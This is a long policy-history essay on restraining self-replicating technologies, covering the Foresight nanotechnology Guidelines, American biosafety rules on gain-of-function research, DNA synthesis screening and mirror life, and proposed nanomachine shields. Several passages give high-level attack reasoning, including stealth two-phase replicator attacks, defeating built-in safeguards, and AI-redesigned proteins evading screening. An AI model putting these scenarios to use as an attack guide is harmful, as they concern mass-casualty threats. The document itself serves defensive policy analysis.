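Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, called the document "more like guidelines for formulating regulations than regulations themselves". He had helped write it but doubted several of the tools. Licensing would keep out casual offenders, but people already evade restrictions on high explosives by mixing fertilizer with fuel oil, or through theft, bribery and blackmail. Export controls had worked modestly well for nuclear weapons, but he thought a nanotechnology program would be nearly as hard to detect as a biological one.

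Reynolds put more trust in professional culture. If most nanotechnologists considered the rules morally binding, they would notice misconduct that a government inspector would miss, and new colleagues would pick up the attitude from them. He did not think this was enough by itself. He also preferred safety rules to Joy's proposed limits on knowledge, partly because an American law that restricted research solely to prevent people from learning something might violate the First Amendment.

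### Accidents and adversaries

The safeguards work best against accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that a replicator has five safeguards and each fails by chance once in a thousand escapes. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 10¹⁵ escapes. A single design flaw could disable several safeguards at once, but redundancy still makes accidents much rarer. Jacobstein cites a catalog by Freitas and Merkle of 137 replicator design properties, each of which could serve as a point of control.

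The calculation doesn't help against someone who removes the safeguards on purpose. They could steal the encryption keys, set up another transmitter, supply the vitamin, or design a new machine without these restrictions. Reynolds wrote in 2003 that the real problem with nanotechnology "is not accident, but abuse". He expected built-in safety to be effective against accidents but merely helpful against abuse.

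Kurzweil (2006) came to much the same view. In a July 2005 lecture, he still considered the broadcast architecture a good idea but said that there were ways of defeating it "if you are determined to defeat them". He did not expect anyone to build a mass killer by accident, any more than an atomic bomb. Either would take "very exquisite engineering directed at a destructive goal", and he thought recent history showed that some people would attempt it. In the 2006 Guidelines, Jacobstein wrote more generally that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

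The rule could still make an attack harder. If legitimate companies make only constructors that cannot operate outside their factories, an attacker cannot buy or steal a machine that is nearly ready to spread. He has to develop mobility, a protective shell, a metabolism and onboard control himself. This could take years, and few groups might manage it. How much protection this gives depends on how good design tools have become by then, which nobody in 2000 could estimate.

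Under the rule, inspectors could also treat any artificial machine found reproducing in the wild as illegal without guessing what its maker intended. Kurzweil gave up part of this advantage by making exceptions.

### Kurzweil's two exceptions

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil endorsed the central prohibition on machines that replicate in a natural environment, but he made two exceptions. One was for a planetary immune system of nanomachines that would protect the biosphere against hostile replicators. The other was for self-replicating probes that would explore other planetary systems.

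Kurzweil had argued with Freitas over whether the immune system needed to replicate. Freitas proposed detecting the hostile machines, designing an antidote and producing it in factories, so that the defenders would never have to copy themselves. Kurzweil thought this would work in the early stages but fail once hostile machines became intelligent enough, because a fixed defense that could not multiply would fall behind.

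Kurzweil also described a two-stage attack. Replicators would first spread unnoticed through the biosphere, using only one in a thousand trillion of its carbon atoms. On a signal, they would all start multiplying where they were and would destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. Going from one part in 10¹⁵ to the whole takes about 50 doublings, so finishing in 90 minutes would require one every 108 seconds, about nine times as fast as Drexler's replicator. Kurzweil thought such an attack would leave no time to improvise, so a defense would have to be in place throughout the biosphere before the signal.

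But Kurzweil acknowledged that such a defense "looks just like the first stage of the stealth destroyer scenario". He asked how anyone could tell the two apart but offered no test. An inspector who found replicators in the soil could no longer conclude that someone had broken the law. He would need to know who made them, what instructions they carried and whether anyone had tampered with them.

The probes seem less dangerous because they would copy themselves light-years away, but they would still break both prohibitions Kurzweil supported in 2000. A probe cannot wait years for instructions from Earth, so it has to carry its own codes, and it has to build copies from whatever material it finds. Designers could perhaps make it dependent on conditions that do not exist on Earth, which would preserve the purpose of the Guidelines if not their wording. But the designers would still have to learn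 how to build an autonomous replicator, and someone else could use that knowledge on Earth.

With the exceptions, the rule still requires ordinary companies and laboratories to give up such machines, but humanity as a whole would not relinquish them, because some authority would eventually build and release them. This arrangement is closer to a licensed monopoly, like the right of a few states to hold nuclear weapons. Joy cared about the knowledge behind the machines, and no one would have given that up. Kurzweil could answer that the exceptions lie far in the future and that the prohibition would hold in full until then. On that reading he was proposing a long moratorium, and he did not say who would decide when to end it.

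Rothblatt proposed such a monopoly openly. A treaty would create an International Self-Replicating Technology Organization with exclusive worldwide rights to produce self-replicators. The organization would fund itself by selling the products to its members, who would have to let it monitor companies within their borders. She considered this better than a total ban, and suggested that replicators could be released to limit a disaster if representatives of the people affected consented. Her plan specifies who may build the machines, but it requires the kind of treaty that the Foresight drafters had declined to endorse.

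### Factories without free replicators

After Drexler and Phoenix argued in 2004 that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators, Jacobstein rewrote the Guidelines around factories. Under version 4, which the Foresight Institute published that year, developers should not use self-replicating machines in molecular manufacturing and may use them for other purposes only in "approved and controlled circumstances". Any replicator must depend on supplies or instructions available only where someone deliberately provides them, and must be incapable of evolving.

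Version 4 also turned the rules into scorecards, on which professionals, companies and governments would rate their own compliance with each item from 0 to 5. The maximum scores were 40, 40 and 55 points respectively. Rothblatt objected that the document gave no guidance on what to do with a score. She also thought that rules specific enough for every kind of risk would quickly become too long to count as minimal regulation.

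Version 6, of April 2006, defines the forbidden machine, an autonomous replicator, more exactly as one that contains both the equipment to build a device like itself and the instructions for doing so. A constructor in a broadcast system has the equipment but not the instructions, so it falls outside the definition. Jacobstein suggested that defenders might use such non-autonomous replicators to monitor the environment and respond to attacks, which would give them some of the speed Kurzweil wanted without his exception.

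The change made the central prohibition much easier to obey. If factories can make everything customers want, an honest developer loses almost nothing by giving up free replicators. It also made the prohibition less important, since most honest developers would have had no reason to build such replicators. The factories' products were now the more likely danger. Jacobstein warned of "large quantities of inexpensive and super strong conventional weapon systems", which a factory could produce without violating the rule against autonomous replicators. He thought it might be appropriate to add particular weapons to arms-control treaties.

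Kurzweil agreed that manufacturing did not require self-replication, but he did not think the new designs had settled the matter, because self-replication was still "hidden within the system". A factory that can make almost any machine can presumably make the parts of another factory, so the number of factories could still grow exponentially if their owners supplied material, energy and instructions. The owners could stop this growth, which makes the designs safer, but that protection depends on their willingness to do so.

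### Judging rules for a machine that nobody built

No one has built the kind of replicator that the Guidelines prohibit, so the absence of gray goo is no evidence that they worked. Readers can still judge the Guidelines' logic and look at how far they spread while the technology remained hypothetical.

The Foresight guidelines did not spread far. Their first corporate supporter was Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed Merkle and Freitas and later had Kurzweil on its board. In the Foresight Institute's press release *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), Zyvex's president urged agencies to require a pledge of adherence before they funded advanced nanotechnology. But the American government was not funding any research on nanomachines, according to The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, so a pledge would have applied to almost nothing.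 Jacobstein admitted that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult".

The Guidelines came closest to being written into law in 2003. Peterson and Kurzweil testified to the House science committee that April and then advised on amendments to a nanotechnology bill. Freitas and Merkle report that one amendment drew its wording from the Guidelines. It called for a study of standards for safe nanotechnology, covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies. The final law, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, kept a similar study, whose topics again included self-replicating machines, their release into nature and encryption. It also ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for manufacturing.

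James Lewis, whose firm maintained the Foresight Institute's website, later concluded that the emphasis on escaped replicators had been a "red herring" (Lewis 2009). He thought the behavior of the intelligence controlling such systems mattered more than limits on their copying machinery. He also saw why the Guidelines could not repeat the success of the recombinant DNA rules that had inspired them. Biologists in 1975 already had the technique and needed to show that they could use it safely. Self-replicating nanotechnology was still decades away, most scientists doubted it, and none of the work planned for the next decade depended on rules for containing it.

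One advantage of writing the rules early was that no company yet had a product to protect. Dyson thought the Guidelines perhaps "a bit too cautious" but noted that people could relax them with experience, as biologists had done with theirs. The drafters never got that experience or learned whether a developer close to building a profitable replicator would obey the Guidelines.

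## Narrow restraints in biology since 1974

Biologists, unlike nanotechnologists, wrote their first rules for a technique that laboratories were already using. Governments and scientists have since tried several more narrow restraints on genetics. These cases test whether people keep to a prohibition when they are able to break it, which the Foresight Guidelines for nanotechnology could never test.

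### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to join pieces of DNA from different organisms in a test tube. According to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, people worried that copying genes from a dangerous organism into a common laboratory bacterium might turn the bacterium into a carrier of cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. Other work with the technique could continue.

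Biologists widely accepted the moratorium even though Berg's committee had no power to punish anyone. It was short, and *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, dates the meeting that ended it to February 24–27, 1975. About 140 people, mostly biologists, attended the meeting on the Californian coast.

The participants replaced the pause with containment, as *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out. The riskier an experiment seemed, the stronger its containment had to be. Containment included physical measures, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits because no available containment seemed good enough.

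The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into its Guidelines in 1976. The accidents people had feared did not happen. NIH began to relax the rules within a few years and by the early 1980s had exempted most routine experiments.

The Guidelines still apply, and NIH enforces them through its funding. NIH (2026) calls them "a term and condition of award". An institution that takes NIH support and works with recombinant DNA has to register a biosafety committee and report significant accidents within thirty days. A company that takes no NIH money has no such duty. In August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove "red tape for low-risk research". A virus that nobody has engineered would then come under the same policy as an altered one.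 Biologists in the 1970s had used recombinant DNA as a proxy for danger because they did not yet know which experiments were dangerous.

The moratorium succeeded under easy conditions. The technique was about a year old, few laboratories had mastered it, and nobody was selling a product made with it. Biologists gave up some experiments for seven months and could expect to resume most of them. The restrictions also applied to the same scientists who were worried about causing an accident. The moratorium is good evidence that scientists can hold back voluntarily for a while, but it provides little evidence about a permanent ban or about someone who wants to do harm.

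### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Researchers do this to predict how viruses might evolve and to prepare vaccines. Dispute over the research grew after the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread between mammals. In 2014 the United States government paused funding for some such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In 2017 it ended the pause and had experts review proposals individually instead.

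The pause was a narrow restraint in Kurzweil's sense, since virology as a whole continued. It applied only to federal funding and was designed to be temporary. It led to a review procedure that the government has been rewriting ever since.

A broader oversight policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. Institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), in which he told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". He also accused the Biden administration of having allowed such work with too little oversight. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk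 Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists two notices, from May and June 2025, on how the agency would carry out the order. The second is about terminating or suspending projects.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20 and came more than ten months late. It defines dangerous research by two conditions. The work must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, or changing which hosts it infects. It must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". Work that meets both conditions can receive no federal money. Work that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can be funded after an independent body reviews the proposal and confirms that it falls outside the definition.

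The restraint's scope depends on how people read the definition. A researcher who adapts a human virus to mice in order to test a vaccine changes which hosts it infects. The second part of the definition should exempt most such work, but applying it requires judging an experiment's consequences in advance. The researcher makes the first judgment and must state in writing whether the project qualifies. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project does not qualify. If one is false, the laboratory can lose its grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

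Microbiologists objected that the categories are too wide. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down several of them would impede the country's response to outbreaks. This objection to a narrow ban is the same one Kurzweil raised against broad bans, that they take knowledge away from defenders. The government responded by exempting essential medical products and countermeasures. That is the right kind of exemption, but it works only if reviewers can tell early research on a countermeasure from the research they want to stop, and an experiment that explains how a virus escapes a vaccine could be either.

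The ban also does not cover purely computational work, including the design of new agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on an American list of concern. Institutions that take federal life-science money must report privately funded work in the forbidden categories, but they do not have to stop it. Institutions that take no such money are only strongly encouraged to follow similar procedures. According to a footnote, stopping all American research of this kind would need "additional statutory action".

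Agencies had until November 17, 2026, to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. The suspension Trump ordered in 2025 stays in force until the new system is running.

The last of the seven outcomes on the list is recreating an eradicated or extinct agent. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, takes this prohibition to cover the 1918 influenza virus (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). Kurzweil and Joy jointly objected to the publication of that virus's genome in 2005, but the sequence was already public, and a funding rule cannot withdraw it.

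### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA by sending a sequence as text to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how firms like his own screen these orders. They compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

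Leading suppliers started this themselves when they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The American government published its own guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary.

Gammack calls the result "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, and a firm that skips it can win the customers a careful firm turns away. If nineteen of twenty equally large suppliers screen, they check 95 percent of honest orders, but an attacker who knows which firm doesn't screen will order from that one. Voluntary screening therefore has the weakness that the Foresight drafters saw in a nearly perfect ban, except that here a law could in principle require the last firm to screen.

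In April 2024 the Biden administration tried to close the gap through buyers, with the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from suppliers that followed the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The framework did not order suppliers to screen, but they would have to follow it to sell to these scientists.

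The executive order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace this framework too, this time within 90 days. They took eighteen months, during which suppliers' obligations were unclear. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) treats the order as having cancelled the funding requirement. But on October 2, 2026, Ram still expected a stricter federal standard to begin on October 13 (*New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, 2026). Suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

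The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms of the new policy, issued on November 5. Federally funded scientists may buy DNA only from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA chain. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening programs and try to fool them. Violators can lose their funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

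The policy's rule for benchtop machines resembles the broadcast architecture. The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for some offline use under conditions that NIST will check. A laboratory can own the machine but needs outside permission for each thing it makes. These machines exist, unlike Merkle's assemblers, but the rule is just as vulnerable to an owner who tampers with the equipment. A simpler problem is that the policy applies only to new machines, not to the many already in laboratories.

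That last objection comes from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relayed her views and those of two other specialists from *Science* for Chinese readers. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder. He also pointed to the 50-unit threshold, orders split among several suppliers, and customers without federal grants.

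Only Congress can reach those customers, and by mid-November 2026 it had passed no law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill on January 29 that would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill followed on August 31, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as in committee. NTI, which supports the legislation, hopes a combined bill will pass early in the next Congress.

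In June 2026, executives of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Manufacturers that already pay for screening are thus asking the government to impose it on their rivals, whereas Kurzweil saw competition as a reason restraint fails. They have a commercial interest in such a law, and Hopkins, in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules in its own favor, among the risks. She also thinks that American conditions for market access could spread screening abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers want American customers.

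A screening law would still have to keep up with new sequences. Most screening programs look for resemblance to known sequences, and AI can redesign a protein so that it keeps its function while its sequence looks unfamiliar. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that they had tested screening software against AI-designed proteins and then helped to patch it. The defenders found this weakness first, but the next generation of design tools may make another patch necessary. A screening rule therefore has to require continued testing, as the November policy does by assigning it to NIST.

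### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one of the two. All natural proteins are built from left-handed parts. A mirror organism would be a living cell made entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of scientists called in *Science* for nobody to try. They feared that immune systems, which recognize germs partly by shape, might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread without those limits. Drexler had worried in 1986 about the same kind of replicator, made of different materials.

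The American government took up the idea nineteen months later, in a footnote to its July 2026 policy. The footnote counts the "creation of mirror organisms" as a way of making a biological agent more harmful, so federal money cannot fund it. Wain-Hobson welcomed this as in line with what many signers of the *Science* article wanted. The footnote also makes clear that the policy covers mirror organisms. The general definition leaves this open, because it requires a biological agent to be capable of causing harm, and nobody can show that for an organism that does not exist.

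The restraint on mirror cells is the closest in biology to the Foresight ban on machines that replicate in the wild. It forbids one self-replicator before anyone can build it and leaves the surrounding science alone. It has been adopted more widely than the Foresight rule was, perhaps because the federal government funds a great deal of biology and can attach conditions to its grants. As with other such restraints, private and foreign laboratories remain free to try. It is still weak evidence that prohibition works, because nobody has yet come close enough to making a mirror cell to be tempted.

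### Why some restraints held better than others

A clear boundary makes a restraint easier to follow, but it may not match the danger well. In 1974 every biologist knew whether an experiment used recombinant DNA, so everyone knew who had to comply. But the technique was a poor guide to danger, and NIH spent years exempting harmless work. The definition of dangerous gain-of-function research follows the danger much more closely, which is why specialists can disagree about whether a given experiment meets it. The boundary for mirror life seems to be clear and also match the danger, because an organism either is a mirror organism or is not, and nearly all the feared danger comes from those that are. Few other hazards in biology have such a boundary, so the mirror-life ban may be hard to copy.

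Whether people accept a restraint depends less on the technology's commercial value than on how much honest people must give up to comply. The recombinant DNA moratorium and the mirror-life ban required little sacrifice because there was no product to give up. Synthetic DNA is a valuable business, but its leading firms accepted screening because they could still sell to nearly all their customers. Gain-of-function research earns little money, but rules on it have met more resistance because some scientists would have to stop their work.

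Because few companies make DNA, regulators can check them far more easily than they could check every laboratory that uses it. This advantage may not last. Benchtop machines let customers make their own DNA, and screening would then depend on the locks inside the machines. Gronvall also notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch.

The main feature the American restraints share is their reliance on research funding. This works quickly because an agency can attach a condition to a grant without waiting for Congress, and most university scientists cannot afford to lose their grants. But the next administration can also undo these conditions. Federal rules on gain-of-function research changed in 2014, 2017, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and one set was dropped the day before it was due to take effect. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that governments also wrote into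 law, gave chemical companies far more stable requirements.

These features explain whether legitimate researchers comply, but they explain less about the person Joy feared, who has no grant to lose and would not sign a statement about his experiment. The moratorium, the gain-of-function rules and the mirror-life ban can hinder him only indirectly, by leaving fewer dangerous organisms and methods for him to steal or copy. Screening is the only one of these restraints meant to stop him directly, and nobody knows how many attackers it has turned away. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in either a natural or a man-made pandemic.

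## Active shields and immune systems against nanotechnology

Narrow restraints mainly bind people who are willing to obey them. Against everyone else, Kurzweil and the nanotechnologists relied on a defense that would already be in place when an attack began. Drexler called it an "active shield" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined nanomachines that would act like white blood cells, fighting dangerous replicators of every kind instead of only blocking them as a fixed wall would.

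Drexler broke the shield's work into sensing, assessing and acting, and used missile defense as his example. A system in space might sense a thousand launches, assess them as a first strike and try to destroy the missiles. If it fired only at launches on that scale, its owner could not use it to attack or to blockade space. Drexler's definition of an active shield included this restraint, because the shield had to protect people without threatening anyone. Against nanotechnology, a shield would have to find replicators, distinguish them from the cells and harmless machines around them, and destroy them faster than they multiply, without ever attacking what it guards.

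### The leading force

Drexler expected a dangerous gap between the first assemblers and the first shield. Only assemblers could build the shield's machines, and a dangerous replicator is far easier to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. So much depended on who controlled the technology during the gap. He called the first organization to develop assemblers the "leading force" and assumed that one or more governments would control it. He wanted the democracies to have a large enough lead to proceed with caution.

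The leading force would use its lead to buy time. It would keep the first replicators behind several walls or in space, and give the public only limited assemblers, which make a fixed set of products. Scientists and hobbyists who needed more freedom would get sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. Each would have a work space no wider than a human hair, surrounded by a diamond shell and a charge that would burn the contents if anyone tried to break in. Only information could leave the laboratory. People could safely test replicators and defenses against each other, and the best defenses would go on to trials in Earthlike environments in space. The leading force might also destroy its records of how it had made the first assemblers. Drexler thought all of this would only delay others. Holding them back indefinitely would take totalitarian policing, which he thought would be about as dangerous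 as the replicators.

Drexler believed an active shield could work mainly because molecular machines have defended cells against molecular replicators through a billion-year arms race. Defenders also fight on home ground, with prepared positions, local knowledge and stockpiles. He added that if automated systems could do engineering a million times faster than people, a one-year lead would be worth a million years of human design work.

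The biological comparison offers limited reassurance because immune systems often fail, as Drexler acknowledged. Species survive because an infection rarely kills every member, but the shield would have only one biosphere to protect, so a defense that saved 99 animals out of 100 would be a poor model for it. The defenders' advantage in design work depended on automated engineers that did not exist in 1986, and would last only until others had them too.

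Drexler also assumed a political situation that made the shield's task easier. He thought the outcome of an open arms race between powers with assemblers would be hard to predict, but he expected the leading force to use its temporary military advantage to stop opponents from catching up. The shield would then face only what attackers could gather in secret within the territory it protected. His case for shields therefore rests on a near-monopoly of force, which rivals would have reason to fear. He worried that the Soviet Union might attack while it still could. To reassure it, he proposed open institutions, international inspection of the shield's key designs, and an invitation to take part.

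### How long gray goo would take

The time available to a shield depends on how fast replicators can spread. Kurzweil estimated this from the carbon in living things, but in web copies of his article the number of carbon atoms does not match the number of copies, so the calculation is redone here. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or 5.5 × 10¹⁷ grams. Twelve grams of carbon contain 6 × 10²³ atoms, so the total is roughly 3 × 10⁴⁰ atoms. If each machine uses a million of them, there is enough carbon for 3 × 10³⁴ machines. Reaching that number from a single machine takes about 115 doublings, which at 100 seconds each is 11,500 seconds, or about 3.2 hours.

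Errors in the amount of carbon or the size of the machine hardly change the total time. Freitas's carbon estimate was twice as large, which adds one doubling. He thought the smallest machine able to consume living matter would need about 70 million atoms, which removes six doublings. The copying time matters much more, because the total is proportional to it. Freitas based his figure of 100 seconds on a machine with two molecular arms, each placing about a million atoms a second, but a replicator might have to wait for scarce materials. In the designs he examined, a shortage of sulfur alone could make copying up to 41 times slower, which would stretch the total from 3.2 hours to more than five days.

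The calculation also assumes that every machine always has raw material within reach. Machines released in one place soon use up what is around them, and then only those at the edge can go on copying. Freitas took the average wind speed, about 10 meters a second, as the limit for drifting machines. At that speed they would need more than three weeks to travel the 20,000 kilometers to the opposite side of the Earth, and people would see them coming. An attacker could shorten the journey by releasing machines in many places. With 100 evenly spaced release sites, Freitas's minimum time falls to three days. With 10,000 it falls to six hours, and with a million to 40 minutes.

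### Waste heat

Freitas thought that waste heat limited replicators more strictly than distance did. Machines that rebuild living matter as diamond-like machinery give off heat. He assumed about 100 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram of new machinery, which was Drexler's estimate for designs that make no special effort to save energy. He then calculated how long the last doubling, in which the machines convert the remaining half of the biosphere, would have to take for the Earth's surface to stay below a given temperature. Without replicators, the average surface temperature in his simple model was 281 kelvin, or 8°C. The table gives his results, converted from seconds, for several levels of energy efficiency.

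| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 1 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 19 months | 2 months | 6 days | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 373 K (100°C) | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas's best-known figure comes from the 285 K row. Replicators that warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, which he considered close to the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. That figure covers only the last doubling. By his rule, the slowed doublings before it would take about as long again, so the attack would last more than three years.

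Faster replicators are easier to detect because they give off the same heat in less time, and defenders can detect that heat early. In one of Freitas's examples, the machines double every 100 seconds until they have warmed the Earth to 300 K, then slow down to avoid warming it further. They reach that temperature after converting only 0.001 percent of living matter. Defenders could respond during the remaining 17 doublings, which take about seven months. Freitas therefore wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface continuously in infrared for hot spots.

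His result depends heavily on the 100 MJ figure. Photosynthesis takes about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon, and Freitas doubted that early nanomachines would be much more efficient than enzymes, which have evolved for eons. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ was possible in theory, though nobody had a design that came close. At 0.1 MJ, the last doubling could take 17 minutes without boiling water. Some of Freitas's other simplifications made the defenders' position look worse than it would be. He left out greenhouse gases, which would add to the warming, and he assumed that the Earth's surface sheds heat as easily as soot does.

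The heat limit applies only to replicators that must keep their food usable, so it doesn't protect against someone who just wants to destroy. On Freitas's figures, machines that kept doubling every 100 seconds would give off enough heat to hold the Earth's surface at the boiling point of water before they had converted a ten-thousandth of living matter. The heat would spoil most of their food, but it would also destroy the biosphere.

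### An attack that hides first

The worst case in Kurzweil (2006) is a two-phase attack, in which replicators spread unnoticed and then multiply on a signal. This avoids both the slow spread and the early heat. Across the whole planet, the hidden machines would contain only about half a kilogram of carbon. At 100 MJ per kilogram, building them would release roughly as much heat as burning a few liters of gasoline, too little for a satellite to detect. The remaining 50 doublings would take about 90 minutes, so a defense would already have to be in place.

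Freitas had analyzed a similar strategy in 2000 and called it Build/Destroy. While the attacking machines are multiplying, they must also hide or defend themselves, whereas the defending machines can concentrate on hunting them. Wrecking a complex machine is also generally easier than building one. Once the attackers stop copying themselves and start destroying, the defenders' only remaining advantage is whatever they prepared in advance. Freitas therefore wanted to catch the attackers while they were still multiplying, by inspecting individual cells.

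He calculated what this would take for every living thing except bacteria. These organisms have about 3 × 10²⁶ cells. Examining each cell for 100 seconds once a year would require 10²¹ monitoring machines. Together they would fill only about 1,000 cubic meters and use 10 gigawatts, around 0.1 percent of the power humanity generated at the time.

Inspecting each cell once a year may be enough, because a growing population is much easier to find than a single machine. One replicator hidden in a cell might escape notice for months, but if 300,000 were hidden in different cells, a monitor would find one about every 100 seconds. A replicator that doubles every 100 seconds would reach that number in half an hour, still far too few for Kurzweil's second phase.

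This estimate assumes that a monitor can identify the replicators it encounters. Freitas listed methods for distinguishing friend from foe as a subject for long-term research, and his examples show how hard this would be. In the air of a congested city, a monitor might have to distinguish replicators from 150 million dust particles in every cubic meter, along with bacteria and fungal spores. On the seabed, Freitas thought instruments could detect the heat of a worldwide infestation once it weighed about 20,000 tonnes. By then, the lowest millimeter of water would contain roughly as many machines as natural cells of similar size. An intelligent attacker would also disguise the machines as bacteria or as part of the shield.

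### Whether the defenders should replicate

Freitas wanted factories to build his non-replicating defenders in large numbers before an attack, and the authorities to store them where they might be needed. By his formula, a defender that destroys a hostile machine in one second can hold back 100 times its own mass of machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds.

His most detailed example is a defense against "gray dust", airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. A single replicator could multiply enough to black out the sky in two days. Instruments would detect the dimming when it reached 1 percent, about three and a half hours before complete darkness. Authorities would then launch 88 kilograms of defensive nanomachines from each of a million sites, roughly one per town. Each machine would carry a piece of an extremely fine net, and together the pieces would cover the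 Earth and sink through the air, filtering out the dust in about 24 hours.

The sky would go dark before the defenders finished their first sweep, unless dust monitors had found the replicators earlier. But gray dust runs on sunlight, so once the replicators filled the sky, they would shade one another and stop multiplying exponentially. A fixed stock of defenders could then catch up. This advantage applies only to gray dust, because replicators that fed on living matter would not run out of energy in the same way.

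Kurzweil (2006) thought a shield would eventually have to replicate itself to keep up with intelligent attackers. He pointed to biology, where evolution produced an immune system whose cells multiply. He allowed that early shields might use the broadcast architecture.

Biology is doubtful evidence that defenders must copy themselves. A body has to multiply its immune cells because it cannot store enough of every kind it might need and has no outside supplier. A society with factories can store some defenders and manufacture others to a new design. If the enemy adapts, the society needs new designs and fast delivery, neither of which requires machines that copy themselves in the open. Kurzweil's case for self-replicating defenders is stronger if the attacker destroys the factories, or if the attack ends before deliveries can arrive, as a 90-minute attack in a remote forest might.

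In *The Superswarm Option*, the novelist Marlow (2004) proposed a self-replicating shield as an alternative to Drexler's, which he thought "seemingly suicidal" because he expected it to put weapons of mass destruction under the control of nonhuman intelligences. Marlow's defenders would be simpler machines that filled the air, the oceans and the ground and multiplied as soon as they found an enemy. Each would constantly transmit an all-clear signal, and its neighbors would counterattack if the signal stopped, so an enemy would gain nothing by destroying a defender before it raised the alarm. The swarm would have no command center to seize, and healthy parts could attack defective ones.

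But any fault that silenced many defenders at once would also look like an attack and start the swarm multiplying. Marlow wanted the swarm to spare living things when it gathered materials, which would limit the damage from a false alarm as long as the swarm still followed that instruction. He admitted nothing could stop a superswarm that went wrong on a large scale. He called the plan insane but thought going without it was probably more insane.

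### The autoimmune objection

A shield able to destroy any replicator might attack the biosphere, just as immune cells sometimes attack the body they belong to. Joy thought this danger ruled out shields altogether. Freitas and Merkle quote his late 2000 response to Freitas, in which he called such a defense "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it."

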